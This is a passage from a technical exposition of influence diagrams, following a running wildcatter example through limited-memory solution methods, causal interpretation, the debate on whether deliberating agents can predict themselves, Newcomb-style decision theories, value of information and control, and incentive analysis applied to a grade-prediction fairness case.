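This works for the wildcatter because his diagram is *soluble*, a property that Lauritzen and Nilsson define using d-separation. A decision passes their test if, given that decision and its observations, the utilities it can affect are d-separated from every other decision and its observations. The best rule for that decision then does not depend on the other rules, so the analyst can fix it, treat the decision as a chance node and look for another decision that passes. The diagram is soluble if every decision eventually passes. Updating each rule once in that order, starting from uniformly random rules, then finds the best plan. Every diagram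 with no-forgetting is soluble, and the analyst can start with the last decision and work backwards.

In a diagram that is not soluble, even starting from random rules can fail to find the best plan. Suppose two drilling crews without a radio must each go to a northern or a southern site. Their firm earns 100 if both go north, 40 if both go south and nothing if they split up. Updating one crew at a time cannot improve a plan that sends both south, because redirecting either crew alone reduces the earnings from 40 to zero. Starting from random rules avoids this problem. If the second crew tosses a coin, the firm averages 50 when the first crew goes north and 20 when it goes south, so the first crew is sent north and the second is then sent to join it. But if the firm instead loses 100 when the first crew goes north and the second goes south, sending the first crew north averages 0, while sending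 it south still averages 20. If updating begins with the first crew, it sends that crew south, then sends the second crew south too, and stops at 40.

*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) proves that finding the best limited-memory plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The problem remains NP-hard even when the treewidth is low and the variables have few values, conditions that would make variable elimination fast in an ordinary diagram. The 2011 version of the paper also shows that under these conditions, an efficient method can get as close to the optimum as the user likes.

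### Integer programming

The formulation that Terho and colleagues published in January 2026 finds the best plan whether or not the diagram assumes no-forgetting, given enough computing time and memory. It turns the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program. A general-purpose solver then maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. The whole-number variables are the zeros and ones in the decision rules, and one constraint for each combination of observations ensures that the plan chooses exactly one action in each case.

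An earlier formulation, Decision Programming, also had a variable for every complete scenario, showing whether the plan allows it. Terho and colleagues noticed that a plan cannot treat two scenarios differently if they contain the same decisions and observations. For example, the wildcatter sees the same thing in "test, closed structure, drill" whether the site is dry, wet or soaking. The new formulation has one variable for each such group of scenarios and calculates the group's contribution to expected utility in advance. This group contributes 21 for the drilling, from the elimination above, minus 0.24 × 10 for the test, or 18.6. The best plan also allows "test, open structure, drill", which contributes 8.0, and "test, no structure, don't drill", which contributes −4.1, for a total of 22.5.

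The new formulation was faster than Decision Programming and an older junction-tree formulation in all three of the paper's main experiments. These used a turbine maintenance problem, a wildcatter with several tests to choose from, and a lake restoration problem that maximised the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. Each size had 50 randomly generated cases, with limits of one hour and 16 GB of memory. The average times in seconds, including the time to build the model, were:

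| Problem | New formulation | Junction tree | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 values per chance variable | 2.6 | 42 | Out of memory |
| Turbine, 6 values per chance variable | 1,111 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Wildcatter, 6 tests | 10 | 804 | 1,878 |
| Wildcatter, 7 tests | 107 | Over an hour | Over an hour |
| Lake, 9 values per continuous variable | 1.1 | 3,080 (37 of 50 solved) | Over an hour |

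The largest turbine problem had fewer than 100,000 variables in the new formulation, about a million in the junction-tree formulation and about 100 million in Decision Programming. But with six wildcatter tests, the new formulation was faster than the junction-tree formulation despite having more variables, so the number of variables alone does not explain its speed.

The number of variables still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables. With eight tests, the wildcatter's problem needed about 30 million variables, and the computation ran out of memory. The experiment also assumed that he chooses all his tests at the start. If he can see one result before ordering the next test, the junction-tree formulation is more efficient. It also performs very well on problems that repeat the same structure every period, such as the pig farm. Terho and colleagues conclude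 that no formulation is best for every type of problem.

### Decisions that repeat

The most common model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. Shachter draws it as an influence diagram with a state, an action and a reward in each period. The state has an information arc to the action. The current state and action have arcs to the next state, and the reward depends on all three.

With no-forgetting, the agent would know every past state and action. But the current state d-separates this history from all future rewards, so the agent can ignore it, and the decision rule stays the same size however long the process runs. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs*, Nilsson and Lauritzen apply this idea more generally by converting an ordinary influence diagram into a limited-memory one that keeps only the observations each decision needs, which can save considerable time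 and memory.

Solving a Markov decision process uses the same averaging and maximising as before. If Vₜ(s) is the value of being in state s at time t, then

Vₜ(s) = max over a of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

where a is the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. If later rewards count for less, a discount factor multiplies the last term.

The pig farm would be a Markov decision process if the vet's test were always right. In the third month, a sick pig would be worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 550 with an injection and 370 without, so the farmer would inject it. A healthy pig would be worth 860 without an injection and 830 with one. The values 550 and 860 then replace the sale prices in the second month's calculation, and he would again inject only a sick pig. In the first month, he would not inject even a sick pig, since it would be worth 624.3 untreated and 601.5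 treated. The plan would be worth 745.9.

With the real, fallible test, the pig's health is a hidden state, and the problem becomes a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Earlier test results still matter once the latest one is known, so the farmer's best rule depends on his records.

### Joining separate models

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends this period-by-period approach to models built from different parts. Its diagrams can have open inputs, which are starting variables without a probability distribution. An analyst joins two diagrams by letting variables in the first supply the inputs of the second. These shared variables are called the bridge.

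In Benthall and Lujan's simplest example, a consumer divides her spending between two periods, and her savings are the bridge between the two parts of the diagram. The analyst can calculate the value of the second period for each level of savings, then use those values to choose spending in the first. Benthall and Lujan prove that this works if the bridge is d-separated from the second part's utilities, given the second part's decisions and observations. As with solubility, the condition ensures that the best rules for later decisions do not depend on the rules used for earlier ones.

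Solving the parts separately can take far fewer evaluations. If each part has 1,000 possible plans, checking every pair takes a million evaluations. With ten possible bridge values, solving the second part for each value and then the first part takes 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. More links between the parts increase the number of evaluations. For example, if spending more in the first period makes the consumer less satisfied in the second because she gets used to it, the bridge must include her past spending as well as her savings. With ten levels of each, there are 100 bridge values and 101,000 evaluations.

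A structural causal decision process repeats one of these diagrams, with the values at the end of each period becoming the inputs for the next. It does not assume that the agent remembers anything. In one example, a consumer cannot tell whether a rise in income is permanent or temporary, and incurs a penalty for remembering past income more accurately. A POMDP normally assumes that the agent keeps a belief based on its whole history without penalty, which is why Benthall and Lujan call their processes strictly more expressive. Lauritzen and Nilsson's diagrams already allowed for forgetful agents, so the main advance is the rules for joining and repeating models. Benthall and Lujan support the savings with proofs and formulas for the amount of computation, but no timed experiments, and they do not guarantee an efficient solution for every model their framework can describe.

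## Do the arcs show causes, and can an agent forecast its own choice?

An arc between two chance nodes need not represent a cause. To solve the wildcatter's problem, Shachter's method reversed the arc from *Oil* to *Seismic result*, which made the test result a parent of the oil. This did not change the best plan, even though the test result does not cause the oil to be there.

Suppose the wildcatter has already ordered the test. The original diagram contains the probabilities of the three types of site and the accuracy of the test. The reversed diagram contains the probabilities of the three results (0.41, 0.35 and 0.24) and the updated probabilities of each type of site given each result. Both give a probability of 0.10 to a soaking site with a closed structure, the original as 0.2 × 0.5 and the reversed as 0.24 × 0.417. They also match on every other combination, so they give the same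 drilling plan.

They differ if someone tampers with the test. Suppose the landowner bribes the survey crew to report a closed structure whatever the instruments show. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes it as do(seismic result = closed). To work out its effects, the analyst deletes the arcs into the variable, fixes its value and leaves the other tables unchanged.

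| Situation | Chance of a soaking site | Expected payoff from drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine closed structure, either diagram | 0.417 | 87.5 |
| Faked closed structure, *Oil* → *Seismic result* | 0.2 | 20 |
| Faked closed structure, *Seismic result* → *Oil* | 0.417 | 87.5 |

The second row is right and the third is wrong. A buyer who knew about the bribe but relied on the reversed diagram might pay 80 for the site and lose 60 on average. In a causal influence diagram, the arcs into chance and utility nodes stand for causes, so deleting arcs in this way correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

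The statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 2002 that analysts draw an intervention on a variable as a separate node, which is an extra parent of that variable. The node has one setting for each value that someone could force on the variable, plus an "idle" setting under which the variable follows its usual table. In the wildcatter's case, we could call the node *Tampering*. The original diagram then contains the collider *Tampering* → *Seismic result* ← *Oil*, and the reversed diagram contains the chain *Tampering* → *Seismic result* → *Oil*.

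The two diagrams now imply different independencies. In the chain, the reading blocks the path, so a wildcatter who sees a closed structure doesn't need to consider whether it is genuine. He does need to in the collider, because if he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a bribe, a closed structure raises his probability of a soaking site only to 0.35, and drilling is worth 66 instead of 87.5.

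### Defining causes through decisions

Deleting arcs works only if the action sets one variable and nothing else. Heckerman and Shachter point out that we may need to know what causes what before we can tell whether it does. They imagine testing whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy by giving him a large sum of money that he knows is stolen. If he minds where the money came from, the gift affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth.

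They therefore define causes in terms of decisions. They start from Savage's idea of a *state of the world*, which determines what would happen under each available act. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, there are four states: he gets cancer either way, neither way, only if he continues, or only if he quits. He can never observe which state holds, because he can't both quit and continue.

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state of the world the decision-maker considers possible, its value would be the same whatever she decided. Otherwise it is responsive, and the decision is a cause of it. The oil is unresponsive to both of the wildcatter's decisions. The seismic result is responsive to *Test*, because he gets a reading only if he orders the test.

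An outcome can be responsive to a decision but probabilistically independent of it. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin. She has a 0.5 chance of winning whether she calls heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arc from her bet to her winning. But her bet is still a cause of whether she wins, because on any given toss the opposite call would have reversed the outcome.

An ordinary diagram can also contain an arc between two variables when the first does not directly cause the second. Heckerman and Shachter describe a physician who recommends a drug, which the patient may or may not take. The recommendation affects recovery only through whether the patient takes the drug. But suppose a gene that the diagram leaves out influences how patients react to both advice and the drug. A patient who takes the drug against advice is then more likely to have certain variants of that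 gene than one who takes it on advice. The recommendation therefore helps to predict recovery even once we know that the patient took the drug, so the diagram needs an arc from the recommendation to recovery.

The definition also allows one chance variable to cause another, but only relative to some decision. Taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation, because the recommendation can't change recovery without changing whether the patient takes the drug. The direction of causation can depend on which decision is available. An experimenter who has a gas cylinder with a movable lid can set the pressure or the volume, but not both at once. If she puts weights on the lid, she sets the pressure, which determines the volume. If she clamps the lid at a chosen height, she sets the volume, which determines the pressure.

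According to Heckerman and Shachter's *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), one advantage of this approach is that a decision-maker doesn't need a causal explanation for every dependence. In the wildcatter's diagram, for example, the oil and the reading are related because the shape of the rock influences both. Geologists look for closed structures because dome-shaped rock traps oil, but pumping out the oil would leave the dome in place. The wildcatter can ignore this, because none of his decisions changes the rock or the oil. To plan, he needs only the right probabilities for what follows each of his acts, and an ordinary influence diagram provides them.

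### What would have happened otherwise

Causal arcs are not enough to answer some questions. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The conditional probability table is the same in both cases, and so is the value of taking the drug. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

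In 1990 Howard proposed a form of influence diagram that can represent the difference. In *Howard canonical form*, every variable that the decisions can affect is a deterministic function of the decisions and of chance variables that the decisions cannot affect. To put a diagram in this form, the analyst adds a node for how the affected variable would respond to each alternative, which Heckerman and Shachter call a *mapping variable*. For the patient, its values are "always recovers", "never recovers", "helped" and "harmed". The analyst has to assess a probability for each value, which can be a lot of extra work because a variable with c values has up to cᵃ possible responses to a decision with a alternatives.

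For the wildcatter, the new node is *What the test would show*. It has an arc from *Oil*, and its table is the test's accuracy table. *Seismic result* copies this node if he orders the test, and otherwise takes the value "no result". If he skips the test, drills and hits a dry hole, we can ask whether the test would have warned him. His decision could not affect what the test would have shown, so the new node would have had the same value if he had ordered the test. At a dry site, there is a 0.6 chance that the test would have shown no structure and stopped him from drilling.

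The general method has the same steps. The analyst makes a second copy of the decisions and of everything responsive to them, then sets the first copy to what actually happened and the second to the alternative decision. Both copies share the unresponsive variables, so evidence from the first updates the probabilities in the second. Heckerman and Shachter's version of canonical form is broader than Howard's because it also allows mapping variables that describe how one chance variable responds to another.

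Everitt, Carey and colleagues use a related model in *Agent Incentives*. In their *structural causal influence models*, each chance or utility variable is a function of its parents and of a background variable, and all the randomness is in the background variables. Decisions have no function until a policy supplies one. The result is then an ordinary structural causal model of the kind Pearl developed, which can be used to work out the effects of interventions and what would have happened otherwise. Heckerman and Shachter show that Pearl's models are a special case of canonical form, with the mapping variables in the role of the background variables. Canonical form can require fewer probabilities; with the gene included, their drug example needs 13 in canonical form and 31 in Pearl's.

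### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Choosing is a sort of intervention. To find out what drilling is worth, the wildcatter sets *Drill* to "drill" and calculates what follows. He does the same for "don't drill" and compares the two. He doesn't need a probability that he will drill, and philosophers disagree about whether he could have one while he is still deciding.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim that an agent cannot forecast her own choice while deliberating. The weak thesis is that she does not give any of her options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis, and they base their arguments on betting.

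A person's betting rate for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the prize. If she considers 90 a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.45. On this approach, her probability of rain is also 0.45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no betting rates for their own current options. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument, which applies to a wildcatter who has no test available. Drilling is worth 20 to him, walking away is worth nothing, and someone offers him a bet that he won't drill. If the bet costs 40 and pays 65, he can take it, walk away and gain 25, more than the 20 from drilling. If it costs 8 and pays 13, he would gain only 5 by walking away, so he refuses the bet and drills. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, but his willingness to bet depends on the net gain, so he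 has no betting rate for walking away. If probabilities are betting rates, he has no probability for it either.

Rabinowicz objects that the wildcatter would take the first bet only if he were sure he would walk away afterwards. If he thought he might drill, he might not risk the 40. To be sure of walking away, he must be certain that he will do whatever is best, and if he can also work out what is best, he is certain of what he will do. The weak thesis rules out that certainty, so the argument for the strong thesis depends on denying the weak one.

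The argument does not require certainty, only that the offer of the bet makes the wildcatter more likely to walk away, because the bet then changes the probability it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz replies that the same argument would rule out probabilities for later choices, which Levi accepts, since a bet offered today on whether the wildcatter will drill next year would also give him a new reason to drill or not. A defender could stipulate that the wildcatter forgets the bet as soon as he makes it. That would stop the bet from influencing next year's choice, but it would not help when he bets and chooses at the same moment, because he has no time to forget.

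In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers Rabinowicz by considering a bet on the option the agent prefers. Suppose the wildcatter prefers to drill, and a bet pays him 10 if he does. He can bet, drill and collect, so he loses nothing by paying any price up to 10. His betting rate for drilling is therefore 1. If this rate is also his probability, he is certain that he will drill and no longer regards walking away as a real possibility. The rule "choose the best option" then has nothing left to exclude. Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to her options.

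Rabinowicz had already objected that being willing to bet and drill together doesn't imply being willing to bet. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but not to accelerate without knowing whether he will swerve. Levi answers that the wildcatter is choosing the combination. If he has chosen to drill but doubts that he will, the drilling isn't under his control, and he is predicting it rather than deliberating about it.

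Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that an agent can have a probability for an event even if betting on the event would interfere with it. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. But he still had a probability for falling asleep before the bet was offered.

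This seems to me the right diagnosis of the betting arguments, though the two cases are not quite alike.

A smaller stake would fix the sleeper's bet, since ten cents is too little to keep most people awake, but it would not fix the wildcatter's bet. He would pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays ten cents if he drills, because he can make sure of winning. At any stake, the bet shows which option he prefers. So bets cannot measure his probability of drilling, but that doesn't mean he has none.

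Hájek also finds a gap in Levi's reasoning. An agent can be certain that she will choose the best option without knowing which option that is, and she finds out by deliberating. A wildcatter who has not finished his calculations may be sure that he will act on the result, and still think it only 70% likely that drilling will turn out to be the better option.

Levi's own conclusion is milder than the slogan. He calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", but does not claim that they are incoherent. Spohn makes a similar point. Hájek replies that some theories do use them. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, for example, an agent starts with probabilities for her options, raises those of the options that look better than her current mixture of options, and repeats this until the probabilities settle. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory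 also seems to need them, because it defines the probability of a state given an act as P(state and act) ÷ P(act). But Rabinowicz notes that an agent could have the conditional probability without having P(state and act) or P(act), and Hájek himself prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic.

Hájek also worries that the gaps would spread from an agent's choices to events that depend on them. If he is deciding between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying either. This is a real problem for a general theory of belief, but influence diagrams already have such gaps and work fine with them. Until the wildcatter adopts a policy, the diagram gives no overall probability for "no result", only one probability if he tests and another if he doesn't.

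*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, by Liu and Price, argues that much of the dispute is about words. The strong thesis holds if a probability is defined as something that shows up in choices between bets, but fails if the definition is slightly broader. Under either definition, an influence diagram can leave its decision nodes without probabilities, because the expected utility of each act does not depend on how likely the agent is to choose it.

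### Newcomb's problem

An agent can calculate the value of an act by conditioning on it, which treats it as evidence, or by intervening on it. Both methods give the same answer in the wildcatter's diagram, because his decision to drill could be evidence about the oil only through the parents of *Drill*, and he already knows their values.

The answers differ in Newcomb's problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give the standard version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

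If she conditions on her choice, the expected winnings are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

If she intervenes on her choice, the prediction stays as it was. Let q be her probability that the million is there. Then the expected winnings are

one box: q × 1,000,000

two boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Evidential decision theory uses the first calculation and recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory uses the second and recommends taking both. With these prizes, the two theories disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

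Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of a choice given the prediction. To get from this to the probability of a prediction given the choice, the agent needs a probability for the prediction, which then fixes a probability for her own choice. Rabinowicz gives the general equations. If the agent sets the accuracy at 99% in both directions, the only consistent probability that she will take one box is 0.5. But the calculation above uses only the probability of the prediction given the choice. An agent who starts with that figure needs no probability for her choice, so this is still a proper decision problem even if the strong thesis is true.

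The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place. Someone who could see inside the opaque box would advise her to take both, whether it was full or empty. The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave as millionaires, while people who take both almost never do.

Much of the disagreement is about whether her choice is more like the genuine seismic reading or the faked one. According to MacDermott and colleagues, she could get the data for the evidential calculation by watching similar agents face the same boxes, while the causal calculation would require an experiment that assigned choices at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. But the predictor probably did foresee the choice she is about to make. Causal theorists reply that her choice still can't change the past, even if it was foreseen.

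Evidential decision theory has an awkward case too. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so the theory seems to advise against it, although abstaining would not prevent cancer. Its defenders answer that a person who notices her craving already has this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. In the graph, the observed craving blocks the path from the act back to the gene, just as the wildcatter's observations block the path from *Drill* to *Oil*.

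### Choosing the rule instead of the act

A predictor who studies an agent in advance responds to how she tends to choose. MacDermott and colleagues represent this tendency with a decision-rule node, an extra parent of the decision whose value is the rule the agent follows in making it. Researchers had already used such nodes to study interventions in games and to identify agents from causal data. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences both the choice and the prediction, which together determine the winnings.

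These graphs are not influence diagrams, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, because the decision has a probability distribution. With the extra node, three ways of choosing correspond to three operations on one graph:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the act. The act is evidence about the rule, the rule is evidence about the prediction, and so one box looks better.
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the act. This cuts the arc from the rule to the act, so the act carries no news about the prediction, and two boxes look better.
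- A policy-based theory intervenes on the rule. This changes both the act and the prediction, and one box looks better.

A variant with two transparent boxes separates the evidential theory from the policy-based one. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Once she sees the million, her choice gives her no more evidence about what is in the box, so the evidential and causal theories both recommend taking the extra $1,000. But an agent who would do this usually finds the box empty. Her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent whose rule is to take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty, has expected winnings of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

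To get the second result, the agent has to evaluate the rule as if she had not yet looked in the box. MacDermott and colleagues call this *updatelessness*. The wildcatter doesn't need it. He will drill in the same cases whether he fixes his drilling rule in advance or waits for the test result, because his rule affects only what he does. With a predictor, the agent's rule also affects the prediction. Following the policy-based theory gives her a higher average payoff, but it requires her to leave $1,000 behind even when she can see both sums of money.

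The decision-rule node also removes a contradiction. If the predictor forecast the act itself and showed the agent the forecast, she could adopt the rule "take one box only if it is empty" and prove any forecast wrong. The graph would contain a cycle from the act to the prediction and back. A prediction of what she would do *on seeing a full box* depends only on her rule, so there is no cycle. If she adopts the contrary rule, she finds the box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing.

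A third problem shows that choosing rules is not always enough. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents running identical source code must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If intervening on an agent's rule means altering one physical copy of the program, the twin is unaffected and the agent should defect. If it means altering what the code computes wherever it runs, the twin changes too and the agent should cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the second view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their theory models a choice as an intervention on a logical fact about the agent's decision function, whereas causal decision theory models it as an intervention on a physical fact about her behaviour.

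MacDermott and colleagues classify six theories by these two features, with the following results:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, but using observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
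| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

They expect AI systems to meet such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code.

Functional decision theory does well in all three problems, but it requires estimating what would happen if a piece of code computed something different everywhere at once. Nobody knows how to do this, whereas an experimenter could in principle estimate the effects of a physical rule by assigning rules to agents at random. There is also no formal theory of logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a practical substitute. It conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it, so it needs no causal model. They find that it differs from functional decision theory only in cases such as the smoking gene, which some philosophers doubt are well defined.

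## What is it worth to observe or to control a variable?

Without a test, the wildcatter's site is worth 20. A diagram in which he sees the oil before drilling gives a value of 55, which is too high. The difference, 35, is what he would gain from a geologist who knew for certain what was underground.

Ronald Howard defined this quantity, the value of information, in 1966. For a variable X and a decision D, it is the gain from adding an information arc:

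value of information = best expected utility with X → D − best expected utility without X → D

The agent uses the best policy for each diagram, so adding or removing the arc may change the policy. The value of control is the gain from letting the agent set a chance node. If the wildcatter could choose how much oil is in the ground, the expected payoff would rise from 20 to 200, so control of the oil is worth 180.

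| Change to the diagram | Before | After | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sees the seismic result before drilling | 20 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| He sees the oil before drilling | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| He sees the oil as well as the seismic result | 32.5 | 55 | 22.5 |
| He sets the oil | 20 | 200 | 180 |

The first row leaves out the 10 the wildcatter pays for the test. The third row shows that the value of an observation depends on what else the agent knows. Seeing the oil is worth less to the wildcatter if he already has a test result, because he can use that result to avoid some of the bad sites.

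These differences are also the most he should pay, as long as he counts dollars as utility. For other agents, the difference only approximates the most they should pay, as *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) points out. The cautious wildcatter in the Harvard case study has a wealth of 100. If his utility is his wealth raised to the power 0.63, which fits the trade he would accept, the site is worth about 3 to him without further information and about 49 if someone tells him for free how much oil there is. The difference is 46, but he would pay only about 44 for the information, because paying makes him poorer and therefore more cautious.

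### Why neither value can be negative

An agent who observes an extra variable can still follow every policy it could follow before, by choosing the same action whatever the variable's value. The best policy with the observation arc is therefore at least as good as the best policy without it. A test can still cause a net loss if it costs more than the information is worth. This argument covers only a single agent. In games, information can harm the player who has it, because other players react to that player having it.

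Information is worth nothing if it would never change the agent's action. Suppose someone offers to tell the wildcatter whether the site is wet, without distinguishing dry from soaking. Drilling earns 50 if the site is wet and an average of 7.1 if it is not, because the gain from a soaking site, weighted by its probability, slightly exceeds the weighted loss from a dry one. He should drill in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing, even though it greatly changes his forecast of the payoff.

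Whether control can hurt depends on what "setting" a variable means. Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose a new rule for how the variable depends on its existing parents. The agent can always keep the old rule, so control cannot hurt. With this power over the seismic result, a wildcatter who had ordered the test could make it perfectly accurate, which would be worth 55 − 32.5 = 22.5. If he could only fix the result at one reading, he would learn nothing from it, and the site's value would fall from 32.5 to 20.

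### Testing for useful observations

An analyst may want to know which observations could help before she has any numbers. For a diagram with one decision, she can find out from the arcs. To test a variable X for a decision D, she first adds an arc from X to D if there isn't one already. This is possible only if X is not a consequence of D. She then checks whether

X ⊥ U_D | D and the other observations at D

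where ⊥ stands for d-separation and U_D for the utility nodes downstream of D. If X is d-separated from those utilities, it is nonrequisite, and the agent can ignore it. Otherwise it is a requisite observation.

Suppose the wildcatter has ordered the test and only has to decide whether to drill. The path *Seismic result* ← *Oil* → *Drilling payoff* is open, so the result is requisite. Now suppose the survey firm also sends him a written report of the result, and the report may contain mistakes. Every path from the report to the payoff passes through the true result, which he already knows, so the report is nonrequisite.

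A variable can also become useful to observe because of what else is observed. Suppose a trader earns 1 if she picks which of two shares will rise. An informant who knows the answer tosses a fair coin, then sends her the name of the right share if it lands tails and the wrong one if it lands heads. Seeing only the message or only the coin leaves her chance of success at 0.5, but seeing both raises it to 1, so together they are worth 0.5. In the graph, the message is a collider between the coin and the share, so observing it opens a path from the coin to her payoff. An analyst who values observations one at a time would judge both worthless. Decision analysts call this approach myopic, and *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) gives a way to calculate these separate values within a single model.

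### Proving that the test is right

The test is *sound* if nonrequisite observations never have any value. Soundness follows almost directly from d-separation. Given the agent's other observations and its action, the value of a nonrequisite X makes no difference to the expected utility downstream of the decision. The action cannot affect any other utilities, so an action that is best for one value of X is best for all of them, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring X.

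But a requisite observation does not always have value, as the question about the wet site shows. The most one can prove is that the test is *complete*, meaning that whenever X is requisite, some choice of probabilities and payoffs for that graph gives observing X a positive value. If the test is complete, no other test based on the graph alone can do better.

Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, which first appeared in 1999. Everitt and colleagues found two faults in it. First, the test as stated includes X itself among the known variables. Taken literally, this makes every observation look useless, since a known variable is trivially separated from everything else. The more serious fault is that the proof shows only that the utility depends on X. An observation of X could still have no value, because it could change the spread of the possible payoffs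 without changing their average, or change the average without changing the best action.

For every graph that fails the separation check, Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which the observation has positive value. In the simplest example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and earns 1 for calling it correctly. It earns 1 with the observation and an average of 0.5 without it, so the observation is worth 0.5. If the paths in the graph are longer, the intermediate variables copy the result or the call.

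Colliders need something like the trader's code. The example places a separate fair coin at each fork on the path from X to the utility, with values of +1 or −1. Each collider multiplies the two coins next to it, and the agent observes the product. If X shows the first coin, S₀, and there are two colliders, the agent can calculate

S₀ × (S₀ × S₁) × (S₁ × S₂) = S₂

because each coin multiplied by itself gives 1. Its payoff is its action multiplied by S₂, so it can always earn 1. Without X, the two products say nothing about the sign of S₂, and the best average is 0. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, and separately Lee and Bareinboim, also reached the completeness result in 2020.

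A similar test applies to control. The analyst deletes the information arcs from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. A variable can have a positive value of control if and only if a directed path runs from it to a utility node in this reduced graph. The path may go through the decision, as it does for the seismic result, where control helps by giving the wildcatter better information.

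Only the test for control needs causal arcs. Reversing the arc between *Oil* and *Seismic result* leaves the value of seeing the result at 12.5. But in the reversed diagram, a faked reading changes the probability of oil as a genuine one would, so controlling the reading would seem to be worth 87.5 − 32.5 = 55, when its true value is 22.5.

### What the best decision responds to

Both values can be positive for things an agent cannot actually see or do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would still be valuable, but it cannot shape what the pilot does. They therefore define a *response incentive*, which exists only if the agent has both the means and a reason to respond to a variable. (The counterpart for control is the instrumental control incentive.)

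Their example is a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She knows how many graduate students are in the class, and she has a reason to respond to that number because it affects attendance. She would like to know which students will fall ill, but can't find out in time. She also knows what reviewers thought of her latest paper, but that has no bearing on the test.

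A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing its value from outside would change the decision in some circumstances. The agent doesn't have to observe the variable. The wildcatter never sees the oil before drilling, but replacing a dry site with a soaking one can change the seismic result and therefore his decision. A graph allows a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

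### The grade-prediction example

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. They assume that race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of the student's education, and education influences the university grade. They also assume that gender has no effect on grades.

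High school is a requisite observation because an open path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes its arc to the prediction but keeps the path from race through high school. Using high school can therefore make the model more accurate, which gives it an incentive to respond to race but not to gender.

This matters for counterfactual fairness, a standard under which a prediction is unfair if changing an applicant's race or gender, along with whatever follows from that change, would alter the prediction. Both attributes have a directed path to the prediction in the original graph, so a model could be unfair with respect to either. Everitt and colleagues prove that *every* optimal policy is unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. In this example, accuracy can require unfairness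 with respect to race but never with respect to gender.

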